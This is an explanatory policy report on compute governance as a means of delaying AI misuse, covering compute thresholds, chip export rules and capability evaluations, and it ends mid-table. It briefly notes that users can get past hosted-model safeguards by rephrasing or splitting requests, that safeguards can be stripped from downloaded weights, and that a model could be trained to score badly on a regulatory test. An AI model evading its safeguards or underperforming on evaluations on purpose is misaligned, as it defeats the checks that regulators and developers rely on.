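# Compute governance and the timing of AI misuse risk: what evaluations and monitoring can contribute

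## Compute, misuse and the date a capability becomes available

Compute governance is the use of computing power, or "compute", to influence how artificial intelligence (AI) is developed and used. Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Governments already regulate compute. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and the European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Such measures serve several purposes, from industrial policy to military advantage. One possible purpose is to delay misuse. If a dangerous capability requires a great deal of compute, controls on chips, data centres and large training runs might postpone the date when people who mean harm can use it.

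The most serious forms of such misuse are cyberattacks and the making of biological or chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, but it remains hard to tell how much the need for materials still limits novices. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had. Developers look for uplift with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Some also set capability thresholds, which are stated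 levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

### Training compute and deployment compute

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well on its data. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train the model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation such as one multiplication. Frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, use the most training compute.

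There are two standard ways to estimate the total. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, set out both. One counts the operations that the model's design requires:

training compute = (FLOP per forward pass + FLOP per backward pass) × number of passes

In a forward pass, the model processes one example and produces an output. The training program then calculates how each parameter should change, which is called the backward pass. The backward pass involves two calculations, each requiring about as much compute as the forward pass, so a full pass takes roughly three times as much compute as the forward pass alone. The number of passes is the number of examples multiplied by the number of times the training runs through them.

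The other method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the speed they sustain and the time they run. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second in total and reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

That last figure has legal consequences. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a duty. The European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Providers may use either method of estimation, within a 30% margin of error (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). According to *Training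 Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, the main reason to regulate by training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

Deployment compute, also called inference compute, is the computing power used to run a model after training. It has no fixed total because it accumulates for as long as people use the model. The amount depends on the size of the model, the length of its outputs and the number of copies running. One copy needs far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips for a very large model, while a service with millions of users needs thousands. Developers also improve results through inference scaling, in which a model uses more computation on each question, typically by generating intermediate steps before it answers. The *International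 AI Safety Report 2026* credits this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. The same trained model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much compute it uses per question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares legal regimes that use compute thresholds, including the EU's and a revoked American order with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and finds that none of them ties a legal duty to inference.

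### Why chips are easier to count than data or ideas

A developer needs compute, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates each of these, and the finished model, on four properties that make a thing governable.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
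|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements, but physical facts support those in the first column. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips of 2023 drew more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size needs permits, power lines and a large building. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and capacity one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. A published algorithm or dataset, by contrast, can spread at almost no cost, and removing the original leaves the copies in place. Chip production is also extremely concentrated. At the time of the study, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography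 machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so proposals for oversight often include know-your-customer checks, which require suppliers of chips or computing to establish who their customers are and who controls them.

For misuse, the last column matters more than the first, because an attacker needs a trained model, which is a file, rather than a training cluster. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens model weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and takes this as a reason to govern the hardware instead. But the similarity to software also limits what hardware control can do once the file exists.

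### Routes to a capability

The availability date of a capability is the date on which a given kind of actor can first use it. This date differs between actors. An intelligence service, a criminal gang and a lone individual may gain the same hacking skill years apart. An actor may have several ways to get hold of a model, and its availability date is the earliest date on which any of them becomes possible. Suppose a gang could afford to train a suitable model in 2032, but somebody publishes an equivalent model in 2028. A chip restriction that delays the gang's own training to 2036 would leave its availability date at 2028.

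Compute controls most directly address the risk that malicious actors train their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost no criminal or terrorist group could afford that. Specialised models can be far cheaper. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 needed, and similar design tools could one day assist in weapons work.

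An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its users don't need the compute to train it themselves. Its developer cannot recall it or watch how people use it. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight one, and in some areas it has been short. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts a comparison that OpenAI made in August 2025, in which its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. One test on one date is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it shows that keeping the best model closed does not necessarily keep others from getting the ability. Users can also extend what a downloaded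 model can do through fine-tuning, a short further round of training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through fine-tuning.

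Most people use advanced AI through hosted models, which run on the developer's servers and are reached over the internet, so users need no special hardware. The developer keeps control of the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening content with software classifiers, and enforcing the terms of use. Some developers also practise managed access, giving a powerful model first, or only, to vetted users such as defenders of critical software. Where safeguards hold, a capability can exist for a long time without being available to attackers, but users can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

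Stealing a closed model's weights bypasses all its safeguards, including monitoring. A hacker or disloyal employee who copies the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Such theft is feasible mainly for sophisticated actors such as states, competitors and perhaps major terrorist groups.

In distillation, a developer uses a stronger model to generate outputs and trains a smaller model on them, which transfers part of the stronger model's ability at lower cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distilled models may reach comparable capability while staying below the regulatory thresholds. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes a wider trend of abilities spreading from large systems to compact models that run on consumer devices.

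Attackers can download, steal, query or distil a model only after someone has trained it. A compute limit that binds every capable developer therefore delays every route, whereas a limit on would-be attackers' chips delays only the date on which they could train a model themselves. A dangerous capability can also become available without a new model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) distinguishes gains from extra inference compute, from better surrounding software, and from restricted assets such as private data or specialised tools. A model that was harmless when people downloaded it may become dangerous a year later if someone finds a better way to run it.

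### How falling costs spread a capability

Even if every developer kept its models closed and secure, the training route would widen by itself. The standard account of why comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Their model has two steps. An actor invests *i* dollars in training, and hardware price performance, written f_h, converts the money into a compute budget of *b* operations:

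b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, written f_a, then converts the budget into performance *p*:

p = f_a(b)

Algorithmic efficiency in the ordinary sense is how little compute a fixed level of performance requires; here it appears as the performance that a given budget yields. Substituting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Computation gets cheaper and training methods improve, so the same investment buys a better model each year.

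Two effects follow. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance over time. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect moves the curve to the left and the performance effect moves it up. Both describe the same change, measured either by the cost of a particular capability or by the performance a particular budget can buy.

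Pilz and his co-authors illustrate the consequences with three actors. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier; a secondary actor, such as a smaller company, spends a moderate amount; and an individual can afford very little. "Capability X" appears in any model whose performance passes a certain level. At time 0, no actor can afford to train a model that reaches that level. At time 1, efficiency has improved enough that only the large investor can. At time 2, the secondary actor can too, but by then the large investor has advanced further and may have found a more dangerous Capability Y. At time 3, the individual can also afford X.

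The largest investors should reach most of the dangerous capabilities first because their models are the most advanced, and the same improvements that got them there should later let everyone else follow. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, stress that this spread happens even if the leaders restrict access to their models. They call the interval before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period", and suggest that governments may sometimes have reason to "buy time", including by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

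The model establishes the order of events but not the length of the intervals between them, and the slopes of its curves are only illustrative. The basic version also makes three simplifications, which the paper relaxes in turn. First, it holds spending constant, but the leaders have raised theirs fastest. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. This growth brings the leader's date forward and widens the gap. Second, the basic version gives everyone the same efficiency gains, though leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, which slows the followers down. Third, it lets actors use only models they have trained themselves. Dropping that assumption narrows the gap sharply, because published weights can take an individual from time 3 to time 1 in an afternoon. Finally, the model measures performance by a technical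 score, which tends to rise smoothly, while the practical ability to do something dangerous can appear abruptly, so a forecast of the score may miss the date when that ability appears.

Suppose an authority could limit an actor to a fixed budget of b_max operations. Cheaper chips would no longer help that actor, because the limit applies to operations rather than dollars. The actor would reach Capability X only when better algorithms had raised f_a(b_max) to the required level. As long as algorithms keep improving, a fixed cap only delays that date, and the authority would have to keep lowering the cap to keep X out of reach. Efficiency could also level off short of what X requires, in which case the actor would never reach it, but nobody can tell in advance whether that will happen.

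### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of regulatory target. A frontier target covers whatever systems are most advanced at the time, which continue to need enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the American power grid, and the cost of that ability falls from the moment somebody first achieves it. Toner places misuse among the fixed-capability targets because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one in the world.

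Toner illustrates the difficulty with uranium. If technical progress kept reducing the quantity and enrichment needed for a bomb, inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but they would eventually suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Similarly, she writes that export restrictions on chips are useless for stopping a person from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

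A compute threshold meant to identify frontier models has to rise as leading developers' budgets grow, while one meant to catch a fixed capability has to fall as algorithms improve, until it covers ordinary computers. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and stop using them to track particular capability levels. One objection to treating misuse as a fixed target is that the level of ability that is dangerous depends on the defences it meets. If defenders always have better models than attackers, that level may rise with the frontier. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases, and counts it as one use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

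Those who accept most of this still disagree about what to do with compute. Some would restrict it, so that dangerous capabilities arrive later and society has longer to prepare. Others would leave development largely unrestricted and use compute thresholds to decide which models developers must test before release. Critics of both approaches would rely mainly on other measures and give compute a minor role or none. The disagreement is more about facts than principles. It concerns how long a compute limit can delay a capability before more efficient training or another route makes it available, whether evaluations detect a dangerous capability early enough to act on, and how much regulators can see of chips and training runs. It also concerns whether limits on deployment compute would hinder an attacker who needs only a few copies of a model, and whether the time gained helps defenders more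 than attackers.

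## The case for restricting compute to delay dangerous capabilities

Supporters of restriction point out that every new model begins with a training run. A frontier run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a government that knows where the chips are can block the run before it starts. Once a developer has published the weights, the government cannot undo the release, so if it waits for proof of danger, it may get that proof too late to act. Restriction also delays useful products and the tools that defenders would build with the same models, but a government can lift it if it turns out to be unnecessary.

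Sastry and colleagues give the most detailed account of how control over chips could delay dangerous capabilities. Chips are easy to detect, count and withhold, and they come from very few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties let governments use compute to strengthen three capacities, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and at what scale. Governments could estimate a developer's abilities from public information about its chips, or require cloud companies and developers to report how much compute they use for training. They could also keep an international register of AI chips. More ambitiously, they could monitor the work chips do, using methods that hide the customer's data and model from the inspector.

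Allocation is the ability to influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". Timing matters most for misuse. One option is to change the overall pace of AI progress, for instance by slowing growth in the chip supply. Another is to keep the total supply of compute unchanged and direct more of it to beneficial work. A government might give compute to researchers who find and repair software flaws, so that they have good tools before attackers do.

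Enforcement covers ways of stopping a forbidden training run. Large runs divide the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. If manufacturers limited the speed of the connections between chips, customers could still use them in small groups, but linking thousands for a frontier run would be impractical. This would be a physically enforced "compute cap". Other options include chips that an authority could restrict remotely, and multiparty control, in which several parties must consent before a risky training run can begin.

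The paper does not advocate any of these measures. Its 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, say they disagree about which mechanisms would be desirable, and they stress that small design details could determine whether a policy does good or harm. Some of the ideas are in pilot use, while others still need basic research. The paper makes a strong case that governments could use compute to affect when dangerous capabilities arrive, but a weaker case that they should do so.

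### Keeping chips from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue more directly for keeping AI from people who would misuse it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect great powers to deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage data centres. Deterrence works on an opponent's intentions, but for "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) they would limit capabilities instead. They believe all nations share an interest in doing so, just as all nations share an interest in keeping nuclear material from terrorists.

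*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a nonproliferation policy with three parts. "Compute security" means knowing reliably where high-end chips are and preventing smugglers from supplying them to rogue actors. The paper compares this to controls on fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. "Information security" protects model weights from theft. "AI security" covers the safeguards companies use to detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens.

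To secure compute, governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories and verify that owners had taken obsolete chips out of service. Chip makers could add location reporting to the chips' built-in software. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a well-defined technical problem, but they call enforcing export controls a "wicked" problem, which has no final solution and keeps changing as people respond to each attempt to solve it.

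Compute security alone would do little against a terrorist group, which could not afford to train a frontier model and would need only a few hard-to-track chips to run a downloaded one. A small state that could pay for a large cluster is a more plausible target for this policy. Compute security makes more sense when combined with weight protection, which addresses theft, and company safeguards, which address the misuse of hosted models. This combination is weakest against open-weight release, which Hendrycks and colleagues recognise increases the danger. Securing weights against theft does not help when the developer publishes them, and users can remove many safeguards from a downloaded model. To delay the misuse of open-weight models by restricting compute, a government has to limit the developers who might release them.

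### Caps and pauses

The best-known proposal for a general limit is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It gave no figure in FLOP. The letter asked developers to carry out the pause themselves, in a way that others could verify, and governments to impose a moratorium if they did not, but the leading companies carried on training.

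*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a later and much more specific proposal. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Members would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. The agreement is mainly meant to prevent the creation of AI that humans cannot control, but the paper also lists misuse by malicious actors among the dangers.

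The agreement in this plan would prohibit some research as well as large training runs, because a fixed limit on operations becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Existing hardware is another difficulty, since the cluster of 20,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. Inspectors would need to monitor the cluster's use continuously rather than visit once a year, unless its hardware made a long run impossible, for example through the slow connections that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

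A general cap on compute is arguably the restriction most likely to delay misuse, because it applies to the developers whose models attackers would use. It is also the hardest to achieve, because rival states would have to agree to it and the richest companies in the industry would have to consent or be coerced. Even if adopted, it could not withdraw models that are already public.

### The American rule on rented chips

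Governments have so far preferred to restrict particular customers. The largest such measure now in force is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. It became public on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order.

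The rule concerns rented chips. American controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but apparently not from renting time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

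BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that the centre will give companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of each number in bits

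Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two rates comparable. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned. The limit therefore corresponds to about 750 H100s, a figure from the news site TechCrunch cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

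A cluster of that size is useful but far from the frontier. At the per-chip speed assumed for the 20,000-chip cluster, 750 chips would need almost 13 months to perform the 10^25 operations that the larger cluster completes in two weeks. A customer below the limit can still fine-tune models, run experiments and operate many copies of a finished model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) nevertheless calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has now abolished, would have let companies export low-volume orders more than twice that size without a licence.

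The restricted customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The limit applies wherever the data centre is, and operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among linked sites, because BIS adds the sites' capacity together.

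According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the duty also extends to some intermediaries, namely customers from unrestricted countries who train models for a restricted company or provide models to one. Suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

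A data centre also needs authorisation if it begins to serve restricted customers above the limit after the chips have arrived, even if it had no part in importing them. Centres already providing such services have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case. Computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

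A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, but BIS's summary of the rule does not include it.

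BIS used the same document to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created a worldwide licensing system for chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The repeal matters for misuse because the rule had a broader purpose. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described the changes as designed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors generally. The repeal also removed the export control on model weights, which applied to trained models rather than hardware.

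The new rule may not last in its present form. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while BIS collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's account, dated 3 December, records no amendment. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for everything it has done. BIS used to advise that export law did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress did not pass.

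### From limiting China to limiting misuse

BIS says the rule aims to make it harder for rival states, and especially companies in countries that Washington regards as adversaries, to train advanced models on American chips. The background section lists weapons of mass destruction and "targeted cyber-disruption" as examples of military and intelligence activities that such models might support. Criminals and terrorists are not part of the agency's reasoning.

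The rule could still indirectly delay attackers who depend on free open-weight models, because several of the leading ones come from Chinese laboratories. If those laboratories have less compute, they may take longer to reach a given capability, and would then release models with that capability later.

Each step of that chain can fail. A Chinese laboratory may obtain a licence, buy domestic chips, train more efficiently or distil a stronger model. BIS (2026) opened another source of supply in January, when it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, subject to conditions. Even if a laboratory does fall behind, this delays attackers only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. American companies also release open weights, and the rule does not limit their training.

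Scarce compute might slow the development of Chinese models but also make their developers more willing to release them. A laboratory without enough chips to serve millions of customers earns less by keeping its model closed, so it gives up less revenue by publishing the weights. The rule is too new for anyone to know which effect will be stronger. There is reason to think that export controls could delay some misuse, but a government concerned mainly with misuse would have focused instead on the release of dangerous weights, whatever the developer's nationality.

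### Concentrated power, privacy and commercial secrets

The most serious objection in principle is that the power to decide who may train advanced AI is itself dangerous. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance. A government with a register of every large cluster and the ability to switch off chips could deny computing to political opponents or foreign competitors. Companies that already had permission to train large models would face fewer rivals. The objection is stronger if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of restrictions expect, because it would then matter more who receives exemptions.

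Multiparty control is a partial answer, because no government could then approve or forbid a training run alone. The American rule instead lets one country's agency decide who may rent large amounts of computing in data centres across the world, and American companies receive favourable treatment in the five added countries. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state's bid for sole dominance in AI would invite sabotage by its rivals. They expect cooperation on compute security because great powers all fear terrorists. A control aimed at China cannot rely on that common interest, and it gives Chinese companies a reason to build a supply chain outside American control.

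Privacy and commercial secrecy raise narrower problems. An inspector who can see what rented chips are doing might learn about the personal data a customer is processing, such as medical records. Information about chip orders and the size of training runs can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, or a country's to its enemies. The American rule mostly concerns the identity of customers, and it requires data centres to share information about who owns and controls their clients. The monthly reports for the five countries name the parties and their parent companies, along with the product, quantity and date (National Law Review, 2026). These reports put trade secrets at risk more than personal data, since they do not cover what anyone is computing. BIS does ask about use elsewhere in the rule, for example when an exporter claims the exemption for recommender systems.

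Sastry and colleagues offer five guardrails in reply. Governments should leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone, and should adopt techniques that protect privacy. They should use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, review periodically which technologies they control, and attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every measure. The American rule meets some of these conditions, since its threshold exempts small users and the public can comment. But it took effect before the comment period ended, and BIS's press release describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

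Excluding small-scale computing is probably the most valuable protection for ordinary users, who could then buy and use a few chips without explaining themselves to anyone. It also limits what compute controls can do about misuse. A threshold aimed at a fixed capability has to keep falling as that capability comes to need less compute, so a government that keeps the exemption must eventually give up the control. The authors acknowledge a version of this problem when they list specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute, and they accept that other policies will have to deal with small-scale uses.

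The condition about acting in advance is harder to apply. For most crimes, the state acts only after somebody has done harm. Biological weapons are a strong candidate for earlier action, since punishment after an epidemic would come too late for the victims. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the people who set a limit on training compute do not know which models above it would help to make such a weapon. The limit therefore stops harmless models along with dangerous ones.

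## The case for compute thresholds that trigger evaluations

A government can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine closely, require their developers to test them, and restrict only those that the tests show to be dangerous. The developer of a harmless model would then only have to do some testing and paperwork. Supporters of this approach accept that training compute is a poor guide to danger, but they think it is the best one available before a model exists.

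Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue for compute thresholds that trigger evaluations in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" to decide which developers have to answer questions, and then use more precise measures to decide which safeguards a model needs.

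### Training compute as a first filter

A filter for choosing which models to evaluate has to work early and take little effort to apply. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and the estimate is a single number that doesn't go out of date the way a test of hacking skill does once models can solve every problem in it. A cloud company can check the number against its own records without seeing the customer's data or the model's design, whereas confirming that a model lacks a dangerous skill requires access to the model itself.

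Training compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. If a law instead singled out models by their score on a particular test, a developer could train its model to do badly on that test and lose little else. Better methods do let later developers achieve more with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress in the field, not evasion. That is a fair defence of the developers, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since a capable model below the threshold is equally useful to an attacker whether or not its developer meant to evade the rule.

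Compute is also a proxy for a developer's spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, under what they call a rather optimistic assumption about prices. A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore exempts university groups and most start-ups, at least at first. The amount of compute a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually applies to smaller companies.

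Regulators already use filters of this kind in other areas. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users. Companies above that threshold must assess whether they are doing harm, even though having many users doesn't prove that they are.

Heim and Koessler support using compute only as a filter because it is loosely linked to harm. More compute usually lowers a model's "loss", a measure of its errors in predicting data. Lower loss usually brings greater ability, although some skills appear suddenly and performance on a few tasks has worsened as models grew. Greater ability usually brings greater risk, but how much depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that regulators should attach light duties to crude measures such as compute and reserve burdensome or final ones for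 measures that track danger more closely.

They make an exception for precautions. Someone could steal a model before anyone has finished testing it, so a large training run's compute alone may be enough reason to require strong security from the start. The developer should be able to relax that security if tests later show that the model is harmless. The EU's AI Act allows for this, because a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk.

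The paper is less persuasive about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a broad body of data. They note that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that companies adapting a model would otherwise have to recalculate the total each time. But they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into these later stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. The American state laws count all the training a developer does on its own model, which now looks like the better choice.

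### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Once a model has crossed the compute threshold, other criteria must determine how to treat it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives each kind of threshold a different role. A compute threshold selects models for scrutiny. A capability threshold, such as the ability to give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, triggers additional safeguards. A risk threshold defines how much harm, at what probability, society is willing to accept.

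Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A comparable rule for AI might limit how much a model may increase the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

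Risk thresholds are the ideal basis for decisions because they concern harm directly and let a company compare different dangers on one scale. A company that sets its capability thresholds without them might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biological misuse.

An invented example shows how a risk threshold could produce a capability threshold. Suppose that *N* groups attempt a biological attack each year, that a share *a* of them manage to use a particular model, and that the model raises the chance of success of each group that uses it by *u*. The expected number of additional successful attacks is:

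additional attacks per year = N × a × u

Suppose society will accept at most one additional attack in 10,000 years, and ten groups try each year. If anyone can download the model, *a* is 1, and the model must not raise a group's chance of success by more than 0.001 percentage points. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and its safeguards exclude nine groups out of ten, the limit rises to 0.01 percentage points. The developer would then estimate what level of biological skill gives that much uplift and set its capability threshold there.

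The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are little better than guesses, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to guess low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also criticise companies for focusing on whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, with too little attention to how likely that is, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

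They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk the public should bear, but in practice the companies have decided. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable, and the agreed wording let them define those thresholds by capability.

### From a planned training run to a restriction

The procedure starts when a developer estimates the compute for a planned run. If the estimate exceeds the legal threshold, the developer notifies the regulator. Under the AI Act, it must do so within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. Notification doesn't delay the run, and the run doesn't need the regulator's approval, but officials get some time to arrange their own tests or prepare for the model's arrival.

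Before a new model exists, the developer can only test the previous one and estimate how much more able the next will be. During training, it can test saved copies of the unfinished model. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required a new round of tests whenever "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. After training, the testers should add whatever fine-tuning and tools a determined user might add, since the model may perform much worse without them. Heim and Koessler recommend repeating the tests periodically and for each new family of models, but not for every minor variant. The developer normally chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, sometimes with outside help. The steps that follow testing all depend on the tests detecting a dangerous ability in time.

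After evaluating a model, the company compares the results with its capability thresholds. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks with such thresholds for dangers including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each framework links a threshold to safeguards that the company should have ready before a model crosses it. The company's own leaders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

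If an evaluation finds that a model has a dangerous capability, stronger security makes the weights harder to steal, and a restricted release keeps the capability away from most users. Both measures delay the spread of a capability that already exists. Only a halt to training can delay the development of a capability, and it affects only what further training would have produced, because the developer already has a saved copy of the model that showed the dangerous capability in the test.

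A regime based on tests lets developers create a capability and tries to delay when attackers can use it. This suits people who want defenders to work with powerful models early. But one developer's caution helps only until another releases an equivalent model with fewer restrictions.

Competition also makes companies reluctant to promise a halt. In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

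### What the laws require

The EU, three American states and, for a time, the US federal government have used compute thresholds to impose duties on developers. The state laws use the same threshold and much of the same wording.

| Measure | Dates | Trigger | Main duties | Can the government stop training or release on safety grounds? |
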